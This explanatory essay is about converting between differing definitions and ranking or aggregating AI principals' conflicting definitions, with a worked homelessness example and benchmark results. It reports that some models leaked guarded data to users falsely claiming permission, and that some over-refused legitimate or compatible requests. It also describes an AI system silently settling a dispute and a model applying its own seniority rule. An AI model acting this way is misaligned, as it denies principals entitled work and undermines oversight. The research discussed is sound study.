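Conversion code can also drop people from a total without producing an error. Many conversions join two database tables, and an ordinary join drops any category missing from the crosswalk. If the city's crosswalk had no row for people in hostels, the converted total would omit them. Huang recommends checking that the crosswalk covers every category in the data before running the conversion.

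Language models can help draft the links. In *Can Large Language Models Advance Crosswalks?*, Ma, Huang and Haensch (2025) asked four small open models to match 570 Danish occupation codes from the 1988 scheme with 559 from the 2008 scheme. Each model rated the similarity of every pair on a five-point scale, then chose one match from the pairs it had rated very or extremely similar.

The researchers compared the results with 332 official matches. The best model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 70 per cent on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong matches and missed ones. A simpler method based on text similarity scored 57 per cent. The models' results often differed, with kappa scores between 0.33 and 0.56.

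All four models are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. But the procedure allows only one match per code, so it cannot represent a one-to-many link or estimate its weights. The official matches also cover only codes for which Statistics Denmark found an equivalent, and the rest may well be harder to match.

### Counting people and counting jobs

Statisticians do not have to guess a weight if they have measured the groups that two definitions count differently. Every month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two employment figures. One counts employed people, based on a survey of about 60,000 households. The other counts jobs on payrolls, based on a survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. A nurse who works at two hospitals counts once in the first figure and twice in the second.

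The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys* explains how the agency adjusts the household figure to resemble the payroll figure. It starts with everyone the household survey counts as employed and makes these changes:

| Change | Group | Why the payroll count differs |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract | Workers in agriculture and related industries | It covers non-farm jobs |
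| Subtract | Self-employed people outside agriculture whose businesses are not incorporated | They are not on a payroll |
| Subtract | Unpaid workers in family businesses | They receive no pay |
| Subtract | Workers in private households, such as nannies | It leaves out private households |
| Subtract | Non-agricultural employees on unpaid leave | It includes only people who received pay |
| Add | Non-agricultural employees with more than one job | It includes each of their payroll jobs |

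The Bureau then removes regular seasonal patterns from the result. The adjusted series starts in January 1994 because monthly data on people with several jobs begin then.

Two faults make the adjusted household figure too high. The adjustment for second jobs is based only on a person's main job, so a nurse who runs a market stall at weekends is counted twice despite having one payroll job. Past research also found that the household survey records some independent contractors as employees, so the Bureau does not subtract them with the other self-employed people.

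The two surveys also cover different periods. The household survey asks about one week, usually the one that includes the 12th of the month. The payroll survey uses the employer's whole pay period around that date, usually two weeks but sometimes a month. A person who changes employers during the pay period may appear on two payrolls. The Bureau does not know how much the difference in periods matters and cannot adjust for it. Bowler and Morisi's *Understanding the employment measures from the CPS and CES survey* notes that the adjustment also ignores age. The household survey leaves out workers under 16, while the payroll survey has no age limit.

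The adjusted household figure follows the payroll figure much more closely than the original does, but the two still sometimes diverge. Sampling error explains many of the short-term differences. The Bureau considers a monthly change in employment statistically significant at the 90 per cent level if it is at least about 600,000 in the household survey, compared with 136,000 in the payroll survey. Between 1994 and 2004, household employment changed by about 500,000 in 23 months, while payroll employment did so only once, when a blizzard hit the north-east.

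Longer divergences have other causes. In the 1980s and 1990s, the population estimates used to scale up the household sample grew too slowly, which held down the household figure. The Bureau also investigated whether people were changing jobs more often in the late 1990s, which would have raised the payroll count.

Converting the figures with a single ratio would have worked less well during those years. Bowler and Morisi divided payroll employment by the number of non-agricultural employees in the household survey. This ratio had usually stayed between 1.00 and 1.03, but it began to rise in 1992 and was nearly 1.06 by 2000. An analyst who still used 1.03 in 2000 would have missed almost 3 million jobs for every 100 million employees in the household survey.

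### Coding the same deaths twice

When statisticians replace a whole classification, they may not have separate figures for every group that moves between categories. They can classify the same cases under both systems, a method called dual coding. The United States did this after it adopted the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) for deaths from 1999 onwards. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories, up from about 5,000 in ICD-9. It also changed the rules for choosing the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions.

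Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, used 1,852,671 deaths from 1996, about 80 per cent of that year's total. The deaths already had ICD-9 codes, and the researchers added ICD-10 codes. For each cause *i*, they calculated a comparability ratio,

*C*ᵢ = deaths from cause *i* under ICD-10 ÷ deaths from cause *i* under ICD-9.

For example, septicaemia, a severe blood infection, accounted for 17,791 deaths under ICD-9 and 21,258 under ICD-10, which gives a ratio of 1.1949. The table shows this and four other causes.

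| Cause of death | Ratio | Main reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.6982 | Coders treat pneumonia as the result of many more conditions |
| Viral hepatitis | 0.8343 | Coders choose HIV if the certificate lists both |
| Cancer | 1.0068 | Deaths moving in and out nearly cancel |
| Septicaemia | 1.1949 | Coders choose it over pneumonia, and it now includes septic shock |
| Alzheimer's disease | 1.5536 | It now includes most deaths that ICD-9 classified as presenile dementia |

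CDC, the US public health agency, tells users to multiply the 1998 death rate for a cause by its ratio before comparing it with the 1999 rate. Without this step, deaths from influenza and pneumonia would seem to fall by about 30 per cent in a year because of a change in coding.

A comparability ratio measures only the net change. The ratio for cancer is close to 1, but a substantial number of deaths moved into the category, mostly from pneumonia, while others moved out, many to HIV. CDC warns that a ratio for the whole population may not suit a particular age group, race or sex, because the mix of causes can differ between groups. The city's 20 per cent figure might similarly be right overall but wrong for families, if few families sleep outside.

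The ratio can also go out of date. Nearly all the deaths that ICD-10 added to Alzheimer's disease came from ICD-9's category for presenile dementia, which included death certificates with phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia". Doctors were using such phrases more often, so that category grew faster than the one for Alzheimer's disease.

| Under ICD-9 | 1996 | 1998 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alzheimer's disease | 21,397 | 22,725 |
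| Presenile dementia | 11,877 | 15,672 |
| Both categories together | 33,274 | 38,397 |
| Both together ÷ Alzheimer's disease | 1.56 | 1.69 |

Multiplying the 1998 figure for Alzheimer's disease by the official 1996 ratio gives about 35,300 deaths, roughly 3,100 fewer than adding the two old categories. Anderson and colleagues estimated that the right ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. An analyst who used the 1996 ratio would mistake part of the change in coding for a real increase in deaths. Adding the two categories is also an approximation, but it reflects changes in how doctors describe the disease.

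Dual coding can be a lot of work. The automatic coding software rejected more than 450,000 of the 1996 records, which staff had to set aside to code by hand. Miniño and Anderson's *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* describes a more complete file that the National Center for Health Statistics released later. The file has 2,318,212 records, and all but 0.9 per cent have codes from both revisions. Researchers can use it to calculate ratios for the groups they study.

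An AI developer who changes the definition given to raters could have them label one sample of cases under both the old and the new definition, then use the results to convert older labels. The developer would need to replace the sample as the mix of cases changed.

### When a system acts on a converted figure

Nobody was trying to change the ratio between the two dementia categories, but an AI system that chooses a homelessness programme can directly change the ratio between the city's groups, and may have a reason to.

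In the invented city, definition 1 initially covers 100 of the 500 people in definition 2, or 20 per cent. Suppose the housing office tells the AI system only the total under definition 2. To report to the principal who holds definition 1, the system multiplies that total by 0.2. The table compares its estimates with the true number of people outside after each programme.

| Programme | Total under definition 2 | Estimated number outside | True number outside |
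|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Street outreach | 500 | 100 | 60 |
| Rehousing | 440 | 88 | 90 |
| Prevention | 490 | 98 | 100 |
| Mixed | 465 | 93 | 80 |

The estimate for rehousing is close because 10 of the 60 people that rehousing removes from the total were sleeping outside, which is near one in five. Outreach does not change the total under definition 2, so the estimate stays at 100 while the true number falls to 60.

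More generally, if a programme lowers the number outside by *a* and the number in temporary accommodation by *b*, the ratio predicts a fall of 0.2(*a* + *b*) under definition 1. The true fall is *a*. The two are equal only when *b* = 4*a*, which means the programme shrinks both groups by the same proportion. The ratio of 20 per cent describes the city before the programme, and the programme can change it.

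In the estimates, rehousing is the best programme for people sleeping outside and outreach is the worst, but outreach is actually the best and rehousing is third. Multiplying every total by the same positive number cannot change their order, so a system that converts this way will always choose the programme that is best under definition 2. The principal who holds definition 1 receives figures labelled with their definition, but that definition doesn't affect the choice. If nobody tells them this, the system has in effect silently resolved the disagreement in favour of definition 2.

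Converting in the other direction can make a programme look successful under definition 2 when it isn't. Suppose the system receives only a street count and multiplies it by five to estimate the total. After outreach, the street count is 60 and the estimate is 300. The system would report that 200 fewer people were homeless, but the true total would still be 500. It would also rank outreach above every other programme, because outreach produces the lowest street count.

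These numbers are illustrative, and a real programme might shift the ratio less or more. Searching for a good programme tends to make the problem worse. If a system compares many programmes by a converted figure, some will score well because they help people and others because the conversion overstates their effect, and choosing the highest score favours both kinds. A fixed ratio is safer for comparing past years, because the comparison cannot change those figures.

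Developers would face a similar problem converting one rater's scores into another's. Rescaling works if two raters share a definition but one marks out of 5 and the other out of 10. It does not work for the city's definitions. Prevention and doing nothing both score 0 under definition 1, but under definition 3 prevention scores 140 and doing nothing scores 0, so no formula can calculate the definition 3 scores from the definition 1 scores alone. A reward model trained on one definition therefore cannot supply scores for the other without more information about what each programme does.

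### Recording the groups

The city could also convert results without the ratio if it had the separate group totals needed to recalculate past years. After outreach, for example, the 60 people outside and the 440 in temporary accommodation add up to 500 under definition 2. This is a many-to-one conversion with every weight equal to 1, so if the counts are right, it is exact whichever programme the system chooses.

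A system that has to choose between programmes needs to predict how each programme would change the number of people in each group, as well as keep separate records of the past. For example, a forecast that rehousing will leave 10 fewer people outside and 50 fewer in temporary accommodation can be converted to any of the three definitions. The combined figure, a fall of 60 under definition 2, would not show how many of those people currently sleep outside.

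The groups have to be detailed enough for every definition in use. Three are enough for the city because each broader definition includes everyone in the narrower one. If a fourth principal counted families in hotels but not those in hostels, the city would have to divide the 400 people in temporary accommodation. With *n* definitions, there can be up to 2ⁿ − 1 groups covered by at least one definition, or 7 for three definitions and 31 for five, though in practice many of them would probably be empty.

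To find the groups, someone has to compare the definitions line by line. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare has published such a comparison for two Australian definitions of homelessness, including the logic of the code that applies each one.

Sometimes the city will have only a total, perhaps because a street count is too expensive to repeat. Huang suggests trying several reasonable sets of weights to see whether the conclusion changes. If the share of people sleeping outside could be from 10 to 30 per cent, a total of 500 under definition 2 would mean between 50 and 150 people outside. That range includes both the 100 people outside at the start and the 60 left after outreach, so the city cannot tell from the total alone whether the programme helped.

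With separate forecasts for each group, every principal can see what each programme would achieve under their own definition. They would still want different programmes, and the city would still have to decide whose definition to use for the budget.

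## Deciding whose definition takes priority

The city can also decide in advance whose definition will govern if its principals disagree. This precedence rule does not require anyone to change their mind. Workplaces and legal systems depend on such rules. For example, a manager can overrule an employee, and a national law usually overrides a local one. AI companies have also written precedence rules for their models, which cover all kinds of conflicting instructions, including conflicting definitions.

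### Rankings, domains and defaults

The simplest precedence rule is a strict ranking. The city lists its principals in order, and the AI system uses the definition of whoever comes first. It turns to the second principal's definition only to choose between programmes that tie under the first. No two programmes tie under any of the city's definitions, so only the first principal's definition affects the choice. The system chooses outreach if definition 1 comes first, rehousing if definition 2 does, and prevention if definition 3 does. The mixed programme is never chosen.

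The first principal could leave the others some influence by setting a minimum instead of insisting on the best result. Suppose the principal who holds definition 1 comes first and accepts any programme that takes at least 20 people off the street. Outreach and the mixed programme both qualify. The principal who holds definition 2 would choose the mixed programme, because under that definition it achieves a reduction of 35 and outreach achieves 0. If the minimum were 10, rehousing would also qualify, and the second principal would choose it instead.

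Another kind of rule gives each principal's definition priority in that principal's own area. The United States already does this for homeless children, with one definition for help at school and another for help with rent. As long as their budgets are separate, school districts and the Department of Housing and Urban Development can disagree about whether a family staying in a relative's living room is homeless. If they funded a programme together, they would have to settle whether it was a school matter or a housing matter, and the answer would determine which definition applied.

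The city could instead set a default that named principals may change. For example, definition 2 might apply unless the head of the outreach team or of the housing office asks for another. The system could then start work without waiting for an answer. But people who don't know that a definition is in use won't ask to change it, so a default favours whoever chose it. The city would also need a rule for when the two heads ask for different definitions.

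### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI gives a level of authority to every policy in its Model Spec and every instruction a model receives, a system it calls the chain of command. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the one with more authority, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). For example, if a user asks the model to make fun of them, it should usually do so, because a user's request outranks the default policy against abuse.

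In September 2025 OpenAI set the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Root rules are the parts of the Model Spec that nobody can override in a conversation, and system rules also bind developers and users. Developers are the people and companies that build products on the model, and users are the people who talk to it. Guidelines are defaults, for matters such as tone, that the model may adapt to the context without being asked.

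OpenAI protects a model's defaults on truthfulness and objectivity more strongly than some others. The model should depart from them only when someone explicitly tells it to, so that people can see the change. A definition of homelessness would be safer with this kind of protection. If a model could adjust the definition to suit each user, it could settle the disagreement in every conversation without telling anyone.

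These levels rank people by their role in a software product, which may have nothing to do with their role in the city. If the housing office sets up the agent and writes definition 2 into its instructions, the office is the developer. The outreach team is a user, so definition 2 prevails unless the housing office has allowed users to change it. The housing office outranks the outreach team here because it set up the agent, although nobody in the city decided that it should.

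If all three principals type as users, they have the same rank. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version gave explicit instructions priority over implicit ones, and then later instructions priority over earlier ones. Favouring later instructions makes sense when one person changes their mind, but with three people, the last to write would choose the programme and the other two would have a reason to write again.

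OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's summary of the changes, included in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the new version organizes its guidance around five values, including human agency and faithfulness to human intent, and clarifies how a model should use its judgement in unfamiliar situations. The summary does not mention a new order of authority or a new way to choose between users of equal rank.

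Under the version of Anthropic's constitution published in January 2026, Claude models generally give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, which are the businesses and individuals that build products on Claude, and then to users. The order is not strict. Operators cannot remove certain protections for users, and they lose trust if they ask for something clearly harmful. An operator can also tell Claude how to prioritize several users, and this ranking can vary by domain, with one user having authority over a project's design and another over its resources.

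Under the constitution, if an operator's instructions conflict and one is more cautious than the other, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. This rule helps with whether to discuss drug doses, but not with the city's dispute, because outreach is neither more nor less cautious than prevention. An operator that wanted Claude to handle that dispute would have to rank the two itself.

OpenAI treats unclear instructions differently from conflicting ones. It expects an agent to fill in some missing details while limiting side effects. Under principles it added in September 2025, the agent should stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs, and should prefer reversible actions. These principles limit the damage from a wrong guess, but they do not help the agent choose a definition. For example, a city manager who approved the budget and the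 list of four programmes would have put all four within the agreed scope.

### Testing whether models follow a ranking

Someone who writes a precedence rule also needs to know whether models will obey it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models with a benchmark called Muses-Bench, which they released in April 2026 and later updated. They describe an agent with *N* principals as choosing the action *a* that maximizes

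*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*), with *n* = *N*, subject to *a* ∈ *F*.

Here *U*ᵢ(*a*) is how well action *a* serves principal *i*, given that principal's role and private information, and *w*ᵢ is a priority weight set from outside. *F* is the set of permitted actions. It excludes actions that satisfy a lower-ranked principal's request over a higher-ranked principal's conflicting request, and actions that reveal information to people who have no right to it.

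Because the ranking is part of *F*, no benefit to a lower-ranked principal, however large, can outweigh it. A large weight has the same effect only up to a point. Suppose the city adds up the reductions in its table, with a weight of 1 on definitions 2 and 3. Outreach then scores higher if definition 1 has a weight above 4.25. If prevention lowered the count under definition 3 by 280 instead of 140, the weight would have to exceed 7.25. A strict ranking would choose outreach in both cases without adjustment.

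Yang and colleagues tested the ranking with simulated employees, whose authority ran from level 1 for an intern to level 9 or 10 for a chief executive. In one example, the chief executive wants to halt work on new models and announce this to the company, while an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. The researchers prompted the model to favour the person with more authority in any conflict and to satisfy every request that did not conflict. Software then checked the model's responses against simple requirements, such as a limit of 100 words. Execution accuracy is the percentage of these requirements that the responses met.

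| Model | Accuracy with compatible requests | Accuracy with conflicting requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86% | 62% |

Nearly all the models did worse when requests conflicted, but the conflict may not explain all of the drop. The researchers reran the test on four models with only one person's request at a time. Where requests had conflicted, they kept the highest-ranked person's request, so the model no longer had to overrule anyone.

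| Model | Compatible requests, together | Compatible requests, one alone | Conflicting requests, together | Highest-ranked request, alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.9% | 87.3% | 73.6% | 66.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 86.4% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% | 61.0% | 49.7% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 69.0% | 66.9% | 60.2% | 71.2% |

Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still did much worse on requests from the conflict scenarios even after the rival requests were removed, so those requests were probably harder in themselves. Removing the rival requests helped GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B, so conflict itself seems to have hurt their performance. None of the three newest models in the first table went through this check, so their drops of 3 to 10 points could be due to either conflict or harder requests.

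In a separate test, models only had to list which requests to accept. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 score of 97.3 out of 100, while GPT-5.2 scored 57.1, largely because it accepted only 46 per cent of the requests it should have. A precedence rule is meant to apply only when principals' requests conflict, so a model that also rejects compatible requests denies lower-ranked principals things the rule would allow them.

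Describing the ranking in more detail did not reliably help. When Yang and colleagues added a verified list of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points but Sonnet 4.5 lost 5.8. One likely difficulty is that developers train most models on conversations with a single user. The interfaces in the study had no separate roles for several users, so the researchers put all the requests into one message and labeled each with a name.

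People can undermine a ranking within a domain by lying about their authority. In another Muses-Bench task, the model guarded a resource such as a salary database and had a list of the people allowed to see it. The list did not depend on seniority, and some simulated users falsely claimed to have permission. Over ten rounds of conversation, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 to 91.1. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever leaked anything, but it fulfilled only 60.4 per cent of the requests from people on the list. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking permissions outside the model.

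An agent may also deal with people who have no authority over it, such as a landlord whose flats the city hopes to rent. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models in conversations where the other party tried to extract secrets or concessions. Nine models failed the principal in fewer than 20 per cent of runs. Three failed in more than half, mostly because they were so guarded that they refused the principal's own legitimate requests.

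Newer models may do better on all these tests. The 26 models in Muses-Bench do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, which OpenAI released in November 2026. But even a perfect score would not show whether a ranking was good. The researchers fixed the right answers in advance from the authority levels and a stated company objective, so a model scored points by siding with the chief executive against the engineer, regardless of who had the better idea.

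### Who belongs in the ranking

Before the city can rank its principals, it has to decide who they are. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned AI system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever the effects on other people. A socially aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of society more broadly, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

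The paper gives an example of a failure under each standard. Ted builds a tool to screen job applications and leaves out applicants' race because he wants to avoid bias. The tool uses names, addresses and schools as proxies for race and makes racially biased decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment, because Ted did not get what he wanted. Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network for longer. It does so, but it also increases political polarization, and Mark leaves it running. This is a failure of social alignment, because the system did what Mark wanted but harmed other people.

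If the housing office owned the city's system, and the system chose rehousing because that is best under definition 2, the system would be directly aligned with the office. Households about to lose their homes would get nothing, and better engineering would not help them. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment usually needs outside intervention, through social norms, laws, markets or the design of the technology. They accept that full social alignment cannot be achieved, and propose aligning systems with a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes for society as a whole and leaves others unranked.

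For simplicity, Korinek and Balwit treat whoever creates, operates and controls a system as one operator. The city has three principals with different definitions, so even direct alignment has no clear meaning until somebody ranks or combines those definitions. The principals can therefore disagree before anyone considers the people outside the city's offices.

LaCroix puts more emphasis on the people a system affects than on the "shareholders" who build it or profit from it. He argues that a system can be almost perfectly accurate and completely transparent but still misaligned, because it serves one group of principals to the detriment of others. In predictive policing, the communities that the system affects most have the least opportunity to correct it. For LaCroix, the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices, and he thinks this is a matter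 for institutions more than for engineers.

A precedence rule that ranks only the outreach team, the housing office and the prevention team leaves out the people without homes. This can happen even if nobody argued against including them, because a chain of command ranks only people who send instructions, and the people without homes don't use the software.

Giving everyone affected the power to instruct the system would be hard, since thousands of people would then send it conflicting requests. But rules can protect people who have no power to instruct it. For example, the city council could forbid any programme that increases the number of people sleeping outside, and give that limit priority over every office's instructions. Some of the root rules in the Model Spec similarly protect people who never take part in the conversation. The council would still decide which limits to set, and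 people sleeping outside may have little influence over it.

### Authority and the better definition

People can support a clear order of authority without believing that those at the top have the best definitions. OpenAI argues mainly from predictability and accountability. If the rules are public, people can tell whether a surprising response is a fault or intended, and they can object to the rule itself. OpenAI also argues that more capable models would still need rules, because intelligence alone does not determine how to trade one value against another. And if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for a vast number of people.

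The failure of Statistics Canada's family committee, whose members never had to accept a decision, offers some support for this. In the city, somebody will have to answer for how the budget was spent. Residents can vote out an elected council over its choice, which gives them some control that they would not have over an AI system that chose for itself.

Still, higher rank is not evidence of a better definition. A department head may have final authority on homelessness without having visited a shelter for years, while the most junior caseworker meets families every day who fall outside the official categories. Even someone who knows every case has only their own view of what the budget is for. More experience would improve their estimate of how many people each programme would help, but the three principals in the city already agree on those numbers.

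Yang and colleagues warn against reading their benchmark as a recommendation. They say that a system that encodes only seniority risks reinforcing power inequalities in an organization. In their view, authority should come from an explicit, auditable policy based on who owns a task, who has delegated it or who has consented.

The researchers also tested whether models would favour senior people without being told to. In one version of the test, they gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models were as accurate as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 63.6 per cent, which suggests that it partly relied on job titles even though the prompt told it to ignore them. A model that does this applies its own precedence rule alongside the one people wrote.

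Accountability is a good reason to have someone decide and to make the decision public, but a much weaker reason to choose that person by seniority. If the council approved the money for a stated purpose, it has a better claim to define homelessness than the most senior official involved.

### A right to contest the definition

A city can set a clear order of authority and still let people challenge the results. Yang and colleagues want users to be able to contest an assistant's decision, and LaCroix extends the idea to affected communities, who should be able to contest or reshape the choice of objective itself. The top-ranked definition would then apply unless a challenge succeeded.

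People can challenge the choice of definition only if they know that one was made. If the system announces only that it has chosen outreach to reduce homelessness, a family about to lose its home has no way to tell that a definition excluded them. The announcement would have to name definition 1, explain who gave it priority, and mention that definition 3 would have led to prevention instead. Yang and colleagues suggest logging where each instruction came from, which would also let an outsider check whether the system had followed the ranking.

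Once the city has spent the money on outreach, a successful challenge can change only next year's programme. The city could allow a month for objections before it commits the budget, but the delay might reduce what the programme achieves. As a compromise, the system could follow the Model Spec's rule about preferring reversible actions by starting with work it can stop, such as assessing households, and leaving long contracts until the month is over.

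Someone other than the top-ranked principal should hear the challenge, since that principal has already given their view. Whoever hears it also needs a way to decide without adding a fourth definition of homelessness. A council committee could ask whether the definition fits the purpose the council approved the money for, or whether it leaves out people the city is legally required to help. These questions are narrower than the question of what homelessness really is, and people who disagree about the word could still agree on the answers.

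The people with the most at stake may be the least able to object to a definition. Someone who sleeps in a doorway is unlikely to read the announcement or file an objection within a month, whereas an office with lawyers can object every year. Advocates could help by acting for people without homes, though advocates have their own definitions. The city could also help by reviewing the definition at fixed intervals, even if nobody complained.

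A successful challenge would also leave the whole budget tied to one definition. If the principal who holds definition 3 won an appeal against outreach, the system would switch to prevention, and all 100 people sleeping outside would still be outside at the end of the year.

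## Optimizing under several definitions at once

The city could avoid tying its whole budget to one definition by scoring every programme under all three and combining the scores. It would need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several principals' scores or rankings into one choice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such rules, including equal weighting, consensus, protecting whoever does worst, and drawing lots, and warns that each expresses a different priority about whose interests matter. The choice of rule also affects which programmes the city funds.

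### Five rules and four winners

The simplest rule adds up each programme's reductions under the three definitions. A second adds up the scaled scores from the earlier calculation of what asking is worth, where 1 is the best result under each definition. A third compares programmes in pairs, with one vote per definition. The worst-case rule, or max-min, chooses the programme whose lowest scaled score is highest. The city could also use only definition 1.

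| Programme | Raw sum | Scaled sum | Head-to-head votes won | Worst scaled score | Definition 1 only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Street outreach | 40 | 1.00 | 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 40 |
| Rehousing | 130 | 1.68 | 3 of 3 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Prevention | 150 | 1.17 | 1 of 3 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Mixed | 105 | 1.44 | 2 of 3 | 0.36 | 20 |

Every programme wins under some rule, although nobody disputes what any of them would achieve. Prevention has the highest raw sum. Rehousing has the highest scaled sum and wins each of its votes by 2 to 1. The mixed programme has the best worst case, and outreach is best under definition 1.

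The raw sum isn't neutral, because the definitions are nested and it counts some people more than once. Someone who moves from the street to a secure home lowers all three counts, someone who leaves temporary accommodation lowers two, and someone who is no longer at risk lowers one. If a programme reduces the three groups by *a*, *b* and *c*, its raw sum is 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*, with weights that nobody chose. Prevention has the highest raw sum despite the low weight on people at risk, because it helps 130 of them, far more than any other programme helps in any group. Counting each person once wouldn't be neutral either, because that amounts to adopting definition 3.

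Scaling changes these weights, so that a person sleeping outside counts 6.8 times as much as a person at risk, and someone in temporary accommodation counts 3.3 times as much. The weights also depend on which programmes are available. If outreach could move only 20 people off the street instead of 40, the best result under definition 1 would be 20, and the scaled scores of rehousing and the mixed programme under that definition would double. The mixed programme would then overtake rehousing, by 1.94 to 1.93, although neither programme had changed.

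### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain how AI researchers use it. Harsanyi assumed that each person maximizes expected utility, which is the average of a numerical score over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. He assumed the same of whoever chooses for the group. He also required unanimity: if everyone prefers one gamble to another, the group's choice must agree. A further assumption is that everyone has the same beliefs about what each action would do. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones,

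*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

with weights that do not depend on the outcome.

The city meets these assumptions if each principal cares only about the expected reduction under their own definition, since they all accept the same forecasts. The theorem requires a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights, so it allows both the raw and scaled sums, which use different weights. The next table keeps a weight of 1 on definitions 2 and 3 and varies the weight on definition 1.

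| Weight on definition 1 | Programme with the highest sum |
|---|---|
| Below 3 | Prevention |
| Between 3 and 3.5 | Rehousing |
| Between 3.5 and 4.25 | Mixed |
| Above 4.25 | Street outreach |

Any of the four programmes can therefore rank first without violating Harsanyi's assumptions. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who was neutral about risk and did not know which member of the group they would become should assign the same probability to becoming each one. This argument does not settle what the weights should multiply. Equal weights on the number of people counted favour prevention, while equal weights on scaled scores favour rehousing.

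Harsanyi's assumptions exclude the worst-case rule. Suppose the city tossed a coin between outreach and prevention. The expected reductions would be 20, 5 and 70, so the lowest scaled score would be 0.08, compared with 0 for either programme alone. The worst-case rule would rank the coin toss above both of its possible outcomes, which no maximizer of expected utility would do. A defender of the rule could reply that giving each side a chance is a reason to value the coin toss.

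Principals may also be undecided about their own definitions. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) represents an undecided person by a set of utility functions and extends Harsanyi's theorem to groups of such people. Under one demanding version of unanimity, whoever chooses for the group has to form a weighted sum for every combination of the members' functions. If each of the city's three principals wavered between two definitions, there would be eight combinations. The group would be undecided wherever those sums ranked the programmes differently.

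### Arrow's theorem and majority votes

Many aggregation rules use only rankings, because people find it easier to say which option they prefer than by how much. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such rule can meet five conditions at once when there are more than two options. The table follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

| Condition | Requirement | In the city |
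|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any rankings people might have | Unnecessary if the three definitions are fixed |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties | More than the city needs, since it funds one programme |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Reasonable |
| Non-dictatorship | No single person's strict preferences always prevail | Reasonable, unless the city wants a precedence rule |
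| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two | The scaled sum breaks an equivalent condition for scores |

Majority voting between pairs meets the last three conditions but can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose the city had three other programmes. Programme A would lower the counts under definitions 1, 2 and 3 by 30, 20 and 10. Programme B would lower them by 20, 10 and 30, and programme C by 10, 30 and 20. A beats B under definitions 1 and 2, B beats C under definitions 1 and 3, and C beats A under definitions 2 and 3. Each programme loses to another, a pattern the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

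The city's actual programmes avoid this because they fit on a line, in the order outreach, mixed, rehousing, prevention. Under each definition, one programme is best, and results get steadily worse in either direction from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such "single-peaked" rankings, majority voting always produces a consistent order. The winner is the median of the voters' favourites, which here is rehousing. Nested definitions make such a line more likely, since programmes can run from those aimed at the narrowest group to those aimed at the widest, but programmes A, B and C show that they do not guarantee one.

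Arrow's theorem may not apply to the city for two more reasons. One is that the theorem requires a rule to handle any rankings at all, and the city's rule may not need to. The philosopher Susan Hurley pointed out that a moral criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way. Similarly, Definition 2 puts rehousing above outreach regardless of anyone's preferences. But the principals could adopt other definitions, and next year's programmes could create a new cycle under the present ones.

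The other reason is that the city has counts as well as rankings. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed that numerical scores help only if they are comparable between people. The city's three counts all count people, but this does not make them comparable in Sen's sense. The principals would still have to agree on how much one fewer person sleeping outside matters to one of them, compared with how much one fewer person at risk matters to another.

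Independence also matters for AI systems that compare generated text, because near-copies of one answer can change the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so extra copies have little effect. A developer who uses it still has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as copies.

### Voting on whether a family is homeless

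A definition is partly a preference about whom to help and partly a judgment about which cases a word covers. Principals can compromise on their preferences, but a judgment about whether the word covers a family has to be yes or no, and has to be consistent with the reasons for it. *Judgment aggregation and the discursive dilemma* (Dietrich, 2012) describes the field that studies how groups should form such judgments.

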